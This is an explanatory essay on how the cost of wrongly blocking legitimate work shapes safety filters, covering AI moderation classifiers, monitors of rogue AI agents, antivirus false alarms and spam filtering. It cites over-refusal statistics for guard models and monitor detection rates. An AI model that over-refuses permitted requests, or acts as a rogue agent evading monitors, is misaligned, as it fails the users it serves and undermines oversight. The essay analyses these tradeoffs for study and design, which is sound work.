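# How the cost of blocking legitimate work shapes which AI safety mechanisms are deployed

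## The two kinds of error and who pays for them

A safety mechanism in an AI product is any part of it that can stop a request, an answer or an action. Examples include filters that screen chatbot questions about weapons, monitors that watch AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), and training that teaches language models to decline some requests. These mechanisms make two kinds of error. A false block, or false positive, is a legitimate request, message, file or action that the mechanism stops. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful one that it lets through. The two errors usually hurt different people. A customer who hits a false block can complain or leave, while the harm from a miss often falls on somebody outside the company. That imbalance may affect which mechanisms companies deploy and how strictly they set them. The problem is older than AI and also affects antivirus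 programs, spam filters and card-fraud checks.

Both kinds of error occur in card payments. A false block happens when a bank declines a traveller's valid card for a train ticket abroad, and a miss happens when it approves a thief's purchase of a television with a stolen card number.

Text filters fail in the same two ways. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a set of AI moderators on about 1,400 items from seven existing safety benchmarks, split about evenly between harmful and harmless. Two of the models flagged a harmless item, a person's account of coming out to their parents, as unsafe. A different model passed a harmful item that contained no slur but argued for keeping disabled children out of public schools.

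The false-block rate is the share of legitimate items that a mechanism blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error a model is more prone to. In Hu's test, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

### The threshold and the curve

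Many filters use a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that estimates the probability that a request, answer or action is harmful. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a typical design, in which the guard model's verdict begins with either "safe" or "unsafe". The software converts the weights the model gives those two words into a probability and compares it with the threshold, which the operator can adjust.

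Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harm but also stops more legitimate work. Each setting produces a pair of error rates, and together the pairs form a curve that shows what the classifier can achieve.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2026) measured several points on one such curve. Its classifier, a version of Llama-3-8B trained for safety judgements, wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At its default setting, it caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When false blocks were limited to 5% of harmless items, it caught 46.0% of harmful ones. At 3% it caught 32.2%, and at 1% only 13.8%. Only the threshold changed between these figures, so reducing false blocks meant missing more harmful items.

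A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. In Hu's test, the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a false-block rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%, compared with 40.3% and 10.2% for Mistral-7B. An operator who cared only about these two errors would choose Qwen over Mistral.

Often the comparison is less clear, because two curves can cross. When Chegini and colleagues switched off the written reasoning in their classifier, its overall accuracy fell from 80.6% to 76.9%, but at a 1% false-block rate it caught 40.0% of harmful items, nearly three times as many as with reasoning on. They trace the difference to overconfidence. In one example, the classifier initially gave a harmless request for a short video script about making money with AI tools a 9% probability of being unsafe, but this rose to 99% as its reasoning turned to scams and vulnerable viewers. When a classifier assigns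 such extreme probabilities to its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts, no threshold separates them well. Chegini and colleagues argue that real deployments often need false-block rates below 1%, since wrongly flagging a tenth of harmless queries could drive users away.

### When blocking is worth it

Where on the curve should an operator sit? The standard answer comes from decision theory. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_block the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. Blocking goes wrong only if the item is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Letting the item through goes wrong only if it is harmful, so that costs p × C_miss on average. Blocking is cheaper when

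(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss,

and solving for p gives the rule: block when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version, which also allows for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Only relative costs matter. If one miss is as bad as r false blocks, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r), where r is called the cost ratio. When the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 50%. It is higher when a false block is the worse mistake, as it is for a spam filter that might lose a real message, and far lower when a miss is much worse.

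Blocking something that is probably harmless can therefore be the right decision. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Refusing a good customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, stopping a fraud is worth $20, approving a good payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%. For a $1,000 payment the threshold is about 4%, so most of the $1,000 payments the bank refuses near that threshold will be legitimate.

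### Paying for only part of a miss

The rule takes for granted that whoever sets the threshold pays for both mistakes. Suppose instead that the operator bears only a share s of the cost of a miss, and other people bear the rest. The operator's own best threshold is then

C_block / (C_block + s × C_miss).

If a false block causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 99, an operator who bears both losses in full blocks any request whose probability of harm is above 1 / 100, or 1%. With s = 0.1, the operator bears only 9.9 of the 99 units, and the threshold rises to 1 / 10.9, or about 9.2%. Every request with a probability of harm between 1% and 9.2% now passes. For a request at 5%, the average loss is 4.95 units if it passes and 0.95 if it is blocked, so it should be blocked. But the operator bears only about half a unit of the 4.95, which is less than the 0.95 from blocking, and so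 lets it through. More harm passes even though the classifier's estimate is the same and the operator's arithmetic is correct.

Recent economic models of AI contain the same share under other names. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) sets the total social damage from a breach at (1 + e) times the firm's own loss, where e is outsiders' losses as a multiple of the firm's. A firm that bears one tenth of the damage therefore has e = 9. The firm in that model deploys capable AI more widely than a planner who counted everyone's losses would. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) study companies that choose how much effort to put into checking the output of AI agents. A company that bears less than the full social cost of failures checks too little, and its effort approaches zero as its share does.

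Both results are theoretical, but banking offers a real case. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review article by Anderson and Moore, compares card fraud in the United States and the United Kingdom. American banks generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to bank staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. So when an organization bears only a small share of the losses, the damage may be greater than the formula suggests, because its staff also pay less of the attention that security depends on.

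The operator may not bear all the harm of a false block either. A student whose chemistry question goes unanswered loses an evening, while the company loses perhaps a little goodwill. If the operator bears the same fraction of the harm from false blocks and from misses, the fractions cancel and the threshold returns to 1%. The argument for permissiveness therefore holds only if the operator bears a larger fraction of the harm from false blocks. That is plausible when the user is a paying customer who could switch suppliers, but less obvious when the user is on a free plan and has no alternative.

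### When harm is rare

Most people who use a chatbot or an email account are not trying to hurt anyone. The base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, is often tiny, so even a filter that looks accurate can block many legitimate requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter misses 10% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. The filter would block 90 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

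| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter correctly blocks 90 users and wrongly blocks about 10,000, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked users had asked for anything harmful. Perfect detection would correctly block only ten more, while halving the false-block rate would spare about 5,000 legitimate users.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that watches computer networks for attackers. His example was a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them left by real intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it can flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be genuine. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations and factories to argue that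 staff stop trusting an alarm, and so stop acting on it, well before half of its warnings are false.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors for AI agents. *StepShield* (2026) tested several on records of agent behaviour in which 8.1% of cases were rogue. A monitor that used a language model as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and about 60% of its alerts were correct. A simpler pattern-matching monitor caught 86%, but its false-positive rate was 78%, so only about 9% of its alerts were correct. Both monitors' alerts would be correct less often in real use, where rogue cases are rarer than in the test set. If one case in 10,000 were rogue, fewer than one in 500 of the better monitor's alerts would be correct. Some coding agents reduce false blocks by running a second check on whatever the first one flags.

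A classifier's score also overstates the probability of harm when harm is rarer in use than it was in training. Elkan derived a formula that corrects for this difference in base rates. For example, if a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives a request a 99% probability of harm, but only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the corrected probability is just under 1%.

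Whether a filter benefits its operator depends on both the base rate and the operator's share of the harm. Suppose that one miss does as much harm as 1,000 false blocks, and count each false block as one unit. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests, the 100 harmful requests cause 100,000 units of harm without a filter. With the filter, ten misses and 9,999 false blocks cause 19,999 units, so society gains about 80,000 units from having it. An operator that bears a tenth of the harm from each miss but all of the harm from false blocks loses 10,000 units without the filter and 10,999 with it. That operator is better off raising the threshold or switching the filter off.

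Hu's figures are consistent with this. When harmful content is at most 5% of the total, Hu finds that OLMo can have the lowest total penalty for errors, even though it misses over half of that content, because it wrongly blocks so few legitimate users. Raising the penalty for a miss to that of ten false blocks favours models that miss less. But if only one item in 10,000 is harmful, a miss would have to count as roughly 1,900 false blocks before Qwen2.5-32B had a lower total penalty than OLMo.

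### Why the operator feels one error more

A user whose request is falsely blocked knows that it failed, usually believes the refusal was unfair, and can write to customer support or post a screenshot the same day. A miss tends to leave no trace in the operator's records, since someone who got help with a fraud has no reason to report it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the same problem in software that checks whether an AI agent has finished its task. When the checker wrongly accepts bad work, the system records a success, nobody complains, and "every incentive points at not measuring it." The paper is about quality control, but the same applies to safety filters. An operator learns its false-block rate partly for free, from its own customers, but has to pay people to look for misses.

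Delay also matters, because a cancelled subscription shows up in this month's revenue, while a scam victim may find out weeks later and never learn which tool wrote the message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have little incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that many of these harms fall on third parties, such as people depicted in sexual imagery without their consent. The harm to them isn't reflected in the product's price. The report also warns that a company that takes time for extra testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival.

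### When the imbalance reverses

An operator may still have reason to be strict if a single miss could be catastrophic, because C_miss may be so large that even a small share of it outweighs the operator's losses from false blocks. If a miss is as bad as ten million false blocks and s = 0.1, the operator's best threshold is about one in a million. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so its share shrinks once a disaster is large enough.

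Fines and publicity can also raise the share. If a regulator can fine the company, or a newspaper prints the chatbot's answer, the company loses when someone else is harmed. It may even lose more from a scandal than the victims lost from the harm, which puts s above 1. In the example with costs of 1 and 99, s = 5 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.2%, so the filter blocks legitimate requests that it should let through.

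Competition can also increase investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The businesses bear the cost when a chatbot misbehaves, so safer AI lowers each one's costs and helps it win customers from its rivals. As a result, they invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, which receives only part of the benefit, may invest too little. This mathematical result covers everyday accidents such as bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. In Tsoy's model, safety investment also never makes the product less useful. The result therefore applies to spending that improves the curve, and gives no reason to expect that a company will accept more false blocks on the curve it already has.

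### Three hypotheses

These arguments lead to three predictions about what companies do when false blocks cost them money:

1. Pressure makes filters permissive. Operators raise thresholds, narrow what a filter covers or turn it off, and more harm passes.
2. Pressure produces better classifiers, or gentler responses than blocking. An operator might pay for a more accurate model, ask a person to confirm an action, or use a fallback, which means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.
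3. Fear of a visible disaster makes filters too strict. Operators block large amounts of legitimate work in the areas where one miss would make headlines.

The false-block rate falls both when an operator becomes more permissive and when its classifier improves, so the miss rate is needed to tell the two apart. If misses rise as false blocks fall, the operator has moved along the tradeoff curve. If misses hold steady or fall too, the classifier has improved. A gentler response to flagged requests should instead be tested by how much harm still occurs after the flag. Excessive strictness would show up as a high false-block rate in a few feared subjects, alongside much looser treatment of ordinary harms such as scams.

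Lopsided error rates can have more than one cause. Hu also tested four guard models, built specifically for filtering, and all four had lower false-block rates than the average general-purpose model. But two of them missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 let through 34.5% and ShieldGemma 50.2%. Commercial pressure to avoid false blocks would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler cause that Hu points out for ShieldGemma. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and the test included many more.

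## Antivirus: false alarms counted against the product

Antivirus companies have faced this tradeoff for decades, and independent laboratories regularly measure how often their products miss malware and how often they block legitimate files. The industry calls the second error a false alarm. False alarms create support work for the company, lower its scores in published tests and occasionally lead to lawsuits, so antivirus is a good example of how companies respond when false blocks hurt their business.

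### How a harmless file gets blocked

Most products combine three detection methods. One of them, signature detection, compares a file with patterns taken from known malware. A pattern that describes one exact file almost never matches anything else. A shorter pattern can catch hundreds of variants of the same virus, but it may also match a harmless program that contains similar code.

Heuristic detection looks for suspicious traits or behaviour, such as a program that records keystrokes or rewrites other programs' files. Many products now use trained classifiers to do this. But installers, backup tools and remote-support programs do some of the same things for legitimate reasons.

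Reputation detection relies on how many people have a file, how long it has existed and who signed it. It fails on new or rare software, since a small firm's new payroll tool has no more history than a new virus. Antivirus companies compensate with whitelists of known safe files. They often keep these lists on their own servers, and AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) warns that false alarms can rise when a computer is offline and cannot reach them.

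Products also share mistakes. *Details of False Alarms* (2026), an appendix on the same test from the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, lists every harmless program that each product flagged. Fifteen of the 20 products flagged some part of one package, Thinkgrinder, and several of them license the same detection engine. The laboratory also complains that companies increasingly assume a file is malware because competitors detect it, so agreement between products is weaker evidence than it looks.

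Most false alarms affect few people, but one on a system file can be disastrous, because antivirus software can remove files that Windows needs to run. The vendor sends the same update to all its customers within hours, and every computer with the same version of Windows has the same file, so those computers all fail together.

### McAfee in 2010 and CrowdStrike in 2024

McAfee released virus definition update 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the updated software misidentified svchost.exe, which Windows uses to run many of its background services, as a virus named W32/Wecorl.a. The software quarantined the file, and Microsoft (2010) warned that affected computers would restart repeatedly and might crash to a blue screen.

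Offices were especially exposed because many used a McAfee tool that distributes updates across a whole network. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, an alert from DShield, a group that tracks internet attacks, explains that this tool spread the faulty file faster. The tool could not undo the damage because the affected computers had lost their network connection. McAfee withdrew the update and issued a corrected one. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* describes the company's repair tool, which suppressed the false detection and restored svchost.exe from a spare copy on the same computer.

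Early estimates of the number affected started at 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*. The company's first statement described "moderate to significant performance issues", which understated the problem, since affected computers would not stay on. McAfee later blamed a change in its testing process. It promised two measures that did not require it to catch less malware: extra checks on updates that touch critical system files, and an online whitelist of those files.

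The larger outage of July 19, 2024 began when CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, sent out a faulty content update, a file that specifies which attack patterns its program looks for. The program tried to read data beyond the end of what the update supplied, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. The program had not mistaken a harmless file for a harmful one, so the outage is not evidence about CrowdStrike's false-alarm rate, but it does show how expensive disruption by a security tool can be. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines still needed repair by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike.

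### How testers score false alarms

A product that blocked everything would catch all malware, so a test of detection alone would give it a perfect score. AV-Comparatives therefore tests each product on clean files as well as malware. It sorts products into four groups by how much malware they stop, then lowers the award of any product with more than ten false alarms.

| False alarms | Strongest protection | Second group | Third group | Weakest protection |
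|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Advanced+ | Advanced | Standard | Tested |
| 11–20 | Advanced | Standard | Tested | Tested |
| 21–40 | Standard | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Over 40 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

False alarms can lower a product's award more than missed malware does. In the September 2025 round of AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2025), McAfee stopped all 9,995 malware samples but raised 46 false alarms, and received the lowest award. Trend Micro missed 48 samples but raised only six false alarms, and finished one level higher. In the March 2026 round, four products missed the top award solely because of false alarms. Two of them, F-Secure and TotalAV, had stopped more malware than all the other products.

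AV-TEST, a German laboratory, gives antivirus products up to six points each for protection, speed and "usability", its name for avoiding false alarms. A product can therefore lose as many points for false alarms as for poor protection. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes the usability test, in which testers visit several hundred popular websites, scan a large archive of harmless files, and install and use common programs such as Chrome, recording any warning or block.

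Selinger's *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (2026) reports AV-TEST's results for March and April 2026. The laboratory copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications to each test computer, and 13 of the 14 products earned all six points for usability. The other, EnigmaSoft's SpyHunter, received 3.5 points because it raised 15 false alarms and blocked two programs. Its false-alarm rate was about one in 100,000, the rate that Axelsson calculated an intrusion detector would need for most of its alarms to be real.

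These weightings are a matter of judgement. A software developer may care much more about false alarms on obscure programs than a household that installs only a few well-known ones. In its *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2025), the British laboratory SE Labs invites readers who care more or less about false positives to recalculate the scores with their own weights.

According to AV-Comparatives, some antivirus companies contest the false alarms counted against them by arguing that the flagged program was too new, that few of their customers had it, or that no customer had complained. The laboratory usually rejects these arguments because a rule that misfires on a rare file may later misfire on a common one. Complaints may also fail to reveal false blocks, since the user of an obscure program may believe the warning and delete the program.

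### Did detection get worse?

If penalties for false alarms had made antivirus products more permissive, the products should have missed more malware as false alarms fell. At first glance, this happened between September 2025 and March 2026. The average number of false alarms in AV-Comparatives' test fell from 23 to 14, while the average share of malware that got through rose from 0.08% to 0.21%.

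But the laboratory changed the test in 2026. It now starts with more malware samples than it needs and discards those that every product detected, oldest first, until 10,000 are left. This removes easy cases, so misses would probably have risen even if no company had changed its product. The individual results are more informative.

| Product | False alarms, 2025 | Misses, 2025 | False alarms, 2026 | Misses, 2026 |
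|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| ESET | 10 | 0 | 16 | 7 |
| McAfee | 46 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| F-Secure | 45 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| K7 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 41 |
| Kaspersky | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Microsoft and ESET both went from no misses to seven, but Microsoft's false alarms fell by 24 while ESET's rose by six. McAfee cut its false alarms by more than two thirds and missed only three samples. K7 had more misses and more false alarms. The products that cut false alarms the most did not clearly lose more detection than the rest, so there is no clear sign that companies were mainly raising their thresholds, though a few misses in 10,000 could easily be chance.

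In March 2026 Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms, two, and stopped 99.97% of the malware, while Panda had the most, 54, and stopped 99.17%. Some companies have better classifiers and whitelists. A whitelist is especially useful because it can prevent a false alarm on a known file without loosening the rule that catches malware.

The evidence slightly favours the view that products improved rather than became more permissive. Two test rounds six months apart cannot show what happened when testers first began to penalise false alarms, or how much malware the same companies would catch today without that penalty. AV-Comparatives also reports the number of false alarms but not the number of clean files tested, so readers cannot calculate false-block rates from its counts.

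False-alarm scores also depend on which files are counted. AV-TEST removes what it calls grey areas from its clean set, including password-recovery programs, remote-administration software and commercial keyloggers. AV-Comparatives does not count false alarms on cracks, key generators or other "highly questionable tools". Leaving these programs out of the scoring keeps it fair, since experts could disagree about how to classify them. But these are also the programs on which a company has to choose between blocking legitimate software and letting harmful software through, and it could become much stricter or laxer about them without any change in its score.

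For its malware tests, AV-Comparatives favours recent samples that are already widespread. Attacks aimed at a particular victim are harder to stop. In SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026), only two products, from Kaspersky and Malwarebytes, blocked every targeted attack, while the others missed between one and ten. The report also concluded that false positives "were not an issue". These results are equally consistent with an industry that has become too permissive and with attacks that are hard to recognise at any threshold.

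The tests also don't measure how much damage a false alarm does. AV-Comparatives counts several false alarms on one application as a single error and tolerates ten before it lowers an award. McAfee's mistake in 2010 could therefore have counted as just one of the ten permitted false alarms. The laboratory estimates how many users each flagged file affects, but does not base its ratings on those estimates alone. It notes that errors affecting hundreds of thousands of people seldom show up in a test because companies notice and fix them quickly. Its stricter certification for business products allows no false alarms on common business software, according to a factsheet reposted by the forum user harlan4096 in *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026).

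### When the blocked company sues

Some software is neither clearly malicious nor clearly wanted. It might show constant advertisements, or exaggerate a computer's problems to sell a repair. Antivirus companies often label it adware or a "potentially unwanted program". Unlike the author of a virus, its maker is usually a registered business that can sue over the label.

American law gives companies that filter content considerable protection. In 1991 a federal court held that an online service that filtered nothing was not responsible for offensive material it didn't know about. In 1995 a New York court held that a service that tried to filter was responsible for whatever it missed, which made it safest not to filter. Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which also protects companies that give users tools to block material they consider "objectionable".

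In *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, applied that protection to antivirus software. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's software classified the program as adware and, according to Zango, made it impossible to install or use. The court ruled that Kaspersky was immune from the suit because it supplied a tool for filtering material that it or its users found objectionable. Zango had already shut down by the time of the ruling.

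The second case involved two competing sellers of security software, Malwarebytes and Enigma Software. For eight years neither flagged the other's programs. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of unwanted programs to include software that users did not seem to like, and immediately began flagging Enigma's SpyHunter and RegHunter. Enigma sued in 2017, alleging that the new definition was a pretext for taking its customers.

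A district court dismissed Enigma's case against Malwarebytes under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal by two votes to one in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019). It held that "objectionable" does not cover software that a company objects to for anticompetitive reasons. The court ruled only that Enigma's allegations were enough for the case to continue, and did not find that Malwarebytes had such a motive.

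In 2021 the district court dismissed the suit again, this time on the grounds that the labels were opinions. When Malwarebytes announced the win, it quoted the court's observation that users could see its criteria and release a quarantined program. The Ninth Circuit revived most of the case in 2023, holding that calling a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat" is a factual claim that can be proved false. MLex's *Malwarebytes fails to get US false-advertising suit by rival Enigma dismissed* (2024) reports that the district court refused another request to dismiss in June 2024. By then, seven years after Enigma filed suit, no court had decided whether the labels were false.

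Goldman (2019), in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous*, argued that the 2019 decision would "paralyze" antivirus companies and leave consumers with less protection from unwanted software. The threshold rule shows how that could happen. The simple version treats a correct block as free, but a lawsuit can follow a correct block as easily as a mistaken one. Let L be the expected legal cost of blocking a certain kind of program, whether or not the block is justified. Blocking then pays only when

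p > (C_block + L) / (C_block + s × C_miss).

In the earlier example, a false block costs the company 1 unit and its share of a miss is 9.9. Without legal costs, it blocks when the probability of harm is above 9.2%. If L is 2 units, the threshold rises to 27.5%. If L is above 9.9, the company is better off never blocking that kind of program, even when it is certain the program is harmful. Immunity like Kaspersky's brings L close to zero.

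Under complete immunity, a company that loses customers because its program was wrongly flagged has no way to recover the loss. The antivirus company may even profit from false alarms. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, describes how free trials can sell more subscriptions by reporting more threats, and how flagging a competitor might steer buyers away from it. Antivirus companies then have a commercial reason to block too much. The 2019 ruling restrains that behaviour, but a court cannot establish a company's motive at the start of a case, so an honest company may also have to pay for years of litigation.

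Legal risk gives companies a reason to choose milder responses as well as higher thresholds. Zango complained that Kaspersky blocked its program outright, whereas McAfee, Norton and Webroot warned users and let them continue. A warning that the user can dismiss does less harm to a legitimate business and gives it less to sue over, but it also protects the user less when the program is harmful.

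## Spam filters: when losing a real message costs more than letting spam in

A spam filter has a gentler option than most antivirus programs. It can move a suspicious message to a junk folder, where the recipient can still find it. Researchers recognised early that the right threshold depends on what happens to blocked mail, and by 2000 they had quantified this dependence.

### The price of a lost message

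In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues weighed blocking a real message (a false block) against letting spam through (a miss) in three cases. If the filter deletes blocked mail, they counted one false block as 999 misses, because most users would find losing a real message unacceptable. If the filter returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, they counted a false block as nine misses, to allow for the sender's extra work. If the recipient doesn't care about that extra work, they counted a false block as one miss.

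The weight on a false block, λ, is the inverse of the cost ratio r used earlier. The threshold 1 / (1 + r) therefore becomes λ / (1 + λ), which gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999 for these three weights.

They tested a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as separate evidence for or against spam. The test mail consisted of 2,412 legitimate messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spams. To score the filter, they compared it with having no filter at all:

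total cost ratio = S / (λ × B + M),

where S is the number of spams, B the number of false blocks and M the number of misses. A filter is worth using only if its ratio is above 1. With equal weights, the best version caught 398 spams, missed 83 and blocked two legitimate messages, so its ratio was 481 / (2 + 83), or 5.66.

*An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos et al., 2000) repeated the test on personal mail. The table gives the best ratio at each setting.

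| Misses per false block (λ) | Threshold | Linguists' list | Personal mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.66 | 4.95 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.94 | 2.83 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 2.86 | 0.15 |

At the strictest setting, one false block carries a larger penalty than letting through all 481 spams, so it makes the filter worse than no filter. One version caught 355 of the spams on the linguists' list but blocked two legitimate messages. Its total penalty was 2 × 999 + 126 = 2,124, against 481 with no filter, a ratio of 481 / 2,124 = 0.23. The 2.86 in the table came from a version that blocked no legitimate messages, but only when it used exactly 300 words as evidence. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that anyone could find that number in advance. They concluded that the filter was not good enough to delete mail, but was useful if senders had a way to get a blocked message through.

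### Graham's double counting

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham wrote that missing a legitimate email is roughly ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He compared a filter that loses real mail to "an acne cure that carries a risk of death to the patient."

Graham built this preference into the way his filter counted words. It learned from about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages. If a word appeared b times in the spam and g times in the legitimate mail, the filter gave it a spam probability of

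b / (b + 2g).

The filter counted each appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice. It kept each word's spam probability between 1% and 99% and gave unfamiliar words 40%, assuming that a new word is probably innocent. It then combined the probabilities of the 15 words furthest from 50% and treated the message as spam if the result was above 90%.

A word that appears 40 times in spam and ten times in legitimate mail would have a spam probability of 80% without the doubling and 67% with it. A message with three such words and no other informative ones would score 98.5% without the doubling and go to spam, but with it the message would score 88.9% and reach the inbox.

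Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than five of every 1,000 spams in his own mail and produced no false positives. He found that the exact threshold hardly mattered because few messages had scores in the middle. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he argued that every spam filter should have a "knob" that reduces false positives but lets more spam through.

The default settings of SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up points from many rules, also favor letting spam in over losing real messages. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, its developers set the points so that it would block roughly one legitimate message in 2,500.

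### Blocks that the recipient can undo

A junk folder makes wrongly blocking a real message less harmful, so the filter can be stricter. Suppose that finding a real message in the junk folder is as much trouble as nine missed spams, and losing it for good is as bad as 999. If the recipient always checks the folder, the filter should block messages that are at least 90% likely to be spam, instead of 99.9%. But if the recipient overlooks one wrongly filtered message in ten, the average false block is as bad as 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 999 = 108 missed spams, and the best threshold rises to 99.1%.

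Graham noticed that the better a filter becomes, the less reason people have to look through what it caught, so the few real messages in there are more likely to go unread. In 2012 Gmail began showing a short explanation above each message in the spam folder (Czajka, *Learn why a message ended up in your spam folder*, 2012), but the explanation helps only people who open the folder.

Quarantine works much the same way, except that the mail server holds the message. VPOP3, a mail server from PSCS, can quarantine any message that scores above 100 points. It subtracts 100 points if the sender is on a whitelist, so it almost never quarantines their mail. Some AI products similarly send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

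Using sender reputation makes the average false block less harmful. If a filter reliably passes messages from a user's colleagues and bank, the messages it still blocks by mistake will mostly be less important. Graham warned against relying too much on sender reputation, since an old friend may write from a new address.

Attackers also take advantage of reputation. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), a report on tests in May 2026, describes a phishing message that reached its targets as a genuine notification from Jira, a service companies use to track support requests. The message passed the checks that confirm a message's origin because it came from Jira's servers, but the attacker had written the text, which told Danish recipients that their web domain was suspended.

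### The VBSpam score

Virus Bulletin, a British company that tests security products, combines both errors into one number. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam methodology* gives the formula:

final score = spam catch rate − 5 × false-positive rate,

with both rates in percent. A product needs 98 points to pass, along with reasonably fast delivery. The higher award, VBSpam+, requires a catch rate of at least 99.5% and no false positives, apart from a small allowance for newsletters.

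The weight of five applies to the error rates, not to the number of errors. The May 2026 test used 97,781 spams, 1,177 ordinary legitimate messages and 53 newsletters, so one false positive lowered the score by about 0.42 points, as much as roughly 412 missed spams. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, it would have counted only as much as five missed spams.

Eight of the ten full commercial products in that round earned VBSpam+. They caught between 99.898% and 99.988% of the spam and blocked none of the ordinary legitimate messages.

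False positives can decide whether a spam filter passes a test. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2025) reports that in the previous year's final round, Zoho Mail missed about 888 spam messages, blocked one legitimate message, and passed with a score of 98.651. Coro Email Security, a newcomer, missed only about 244 spam messages but blocked four legitimate ones, and failed with 97.884. Coro's next two results were very different.

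| Coro's results, by report | Spam caught | False positives | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 99.758% | 4 of 1,061 | 97.884 |
| March 2026 | 92.759% | 0 of 845 | 92.759 |
| June 2026 | 99.925% | 0 of 1,177 | 99.925 |

Coro's misses in March included a quarter of the phishing messages. The March result is what one would expect if Coro had raised its threshold to avoid false positives, but Răileanu and Luca (2026) do not report a change of settings. More than half of the misses came from one of the three sources of spam, so the mail may have been harder for Coro to catch. By June, Coro had recovered its catch rate without any new false positives.

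### What Gmail publishes

In April 2012 Google said that less than 1% of the average Gmail inbox was spam and that Gmail wrongly marked less than 1% of legitimate messages as spam. TechZone360's *Gmail Stats Claim its Anti-spam System is Better than Hotmail's* (2012) notes that Microsoft claimed less than 3% spam in the average Hotmail inbox and gave no false-positive rate. In July 2015 Somanchi (2015) reported lower figures on Gmail's official blog: under 0.1% for spam in the inbox and under 0.05% for wanted mail in the spam folder.

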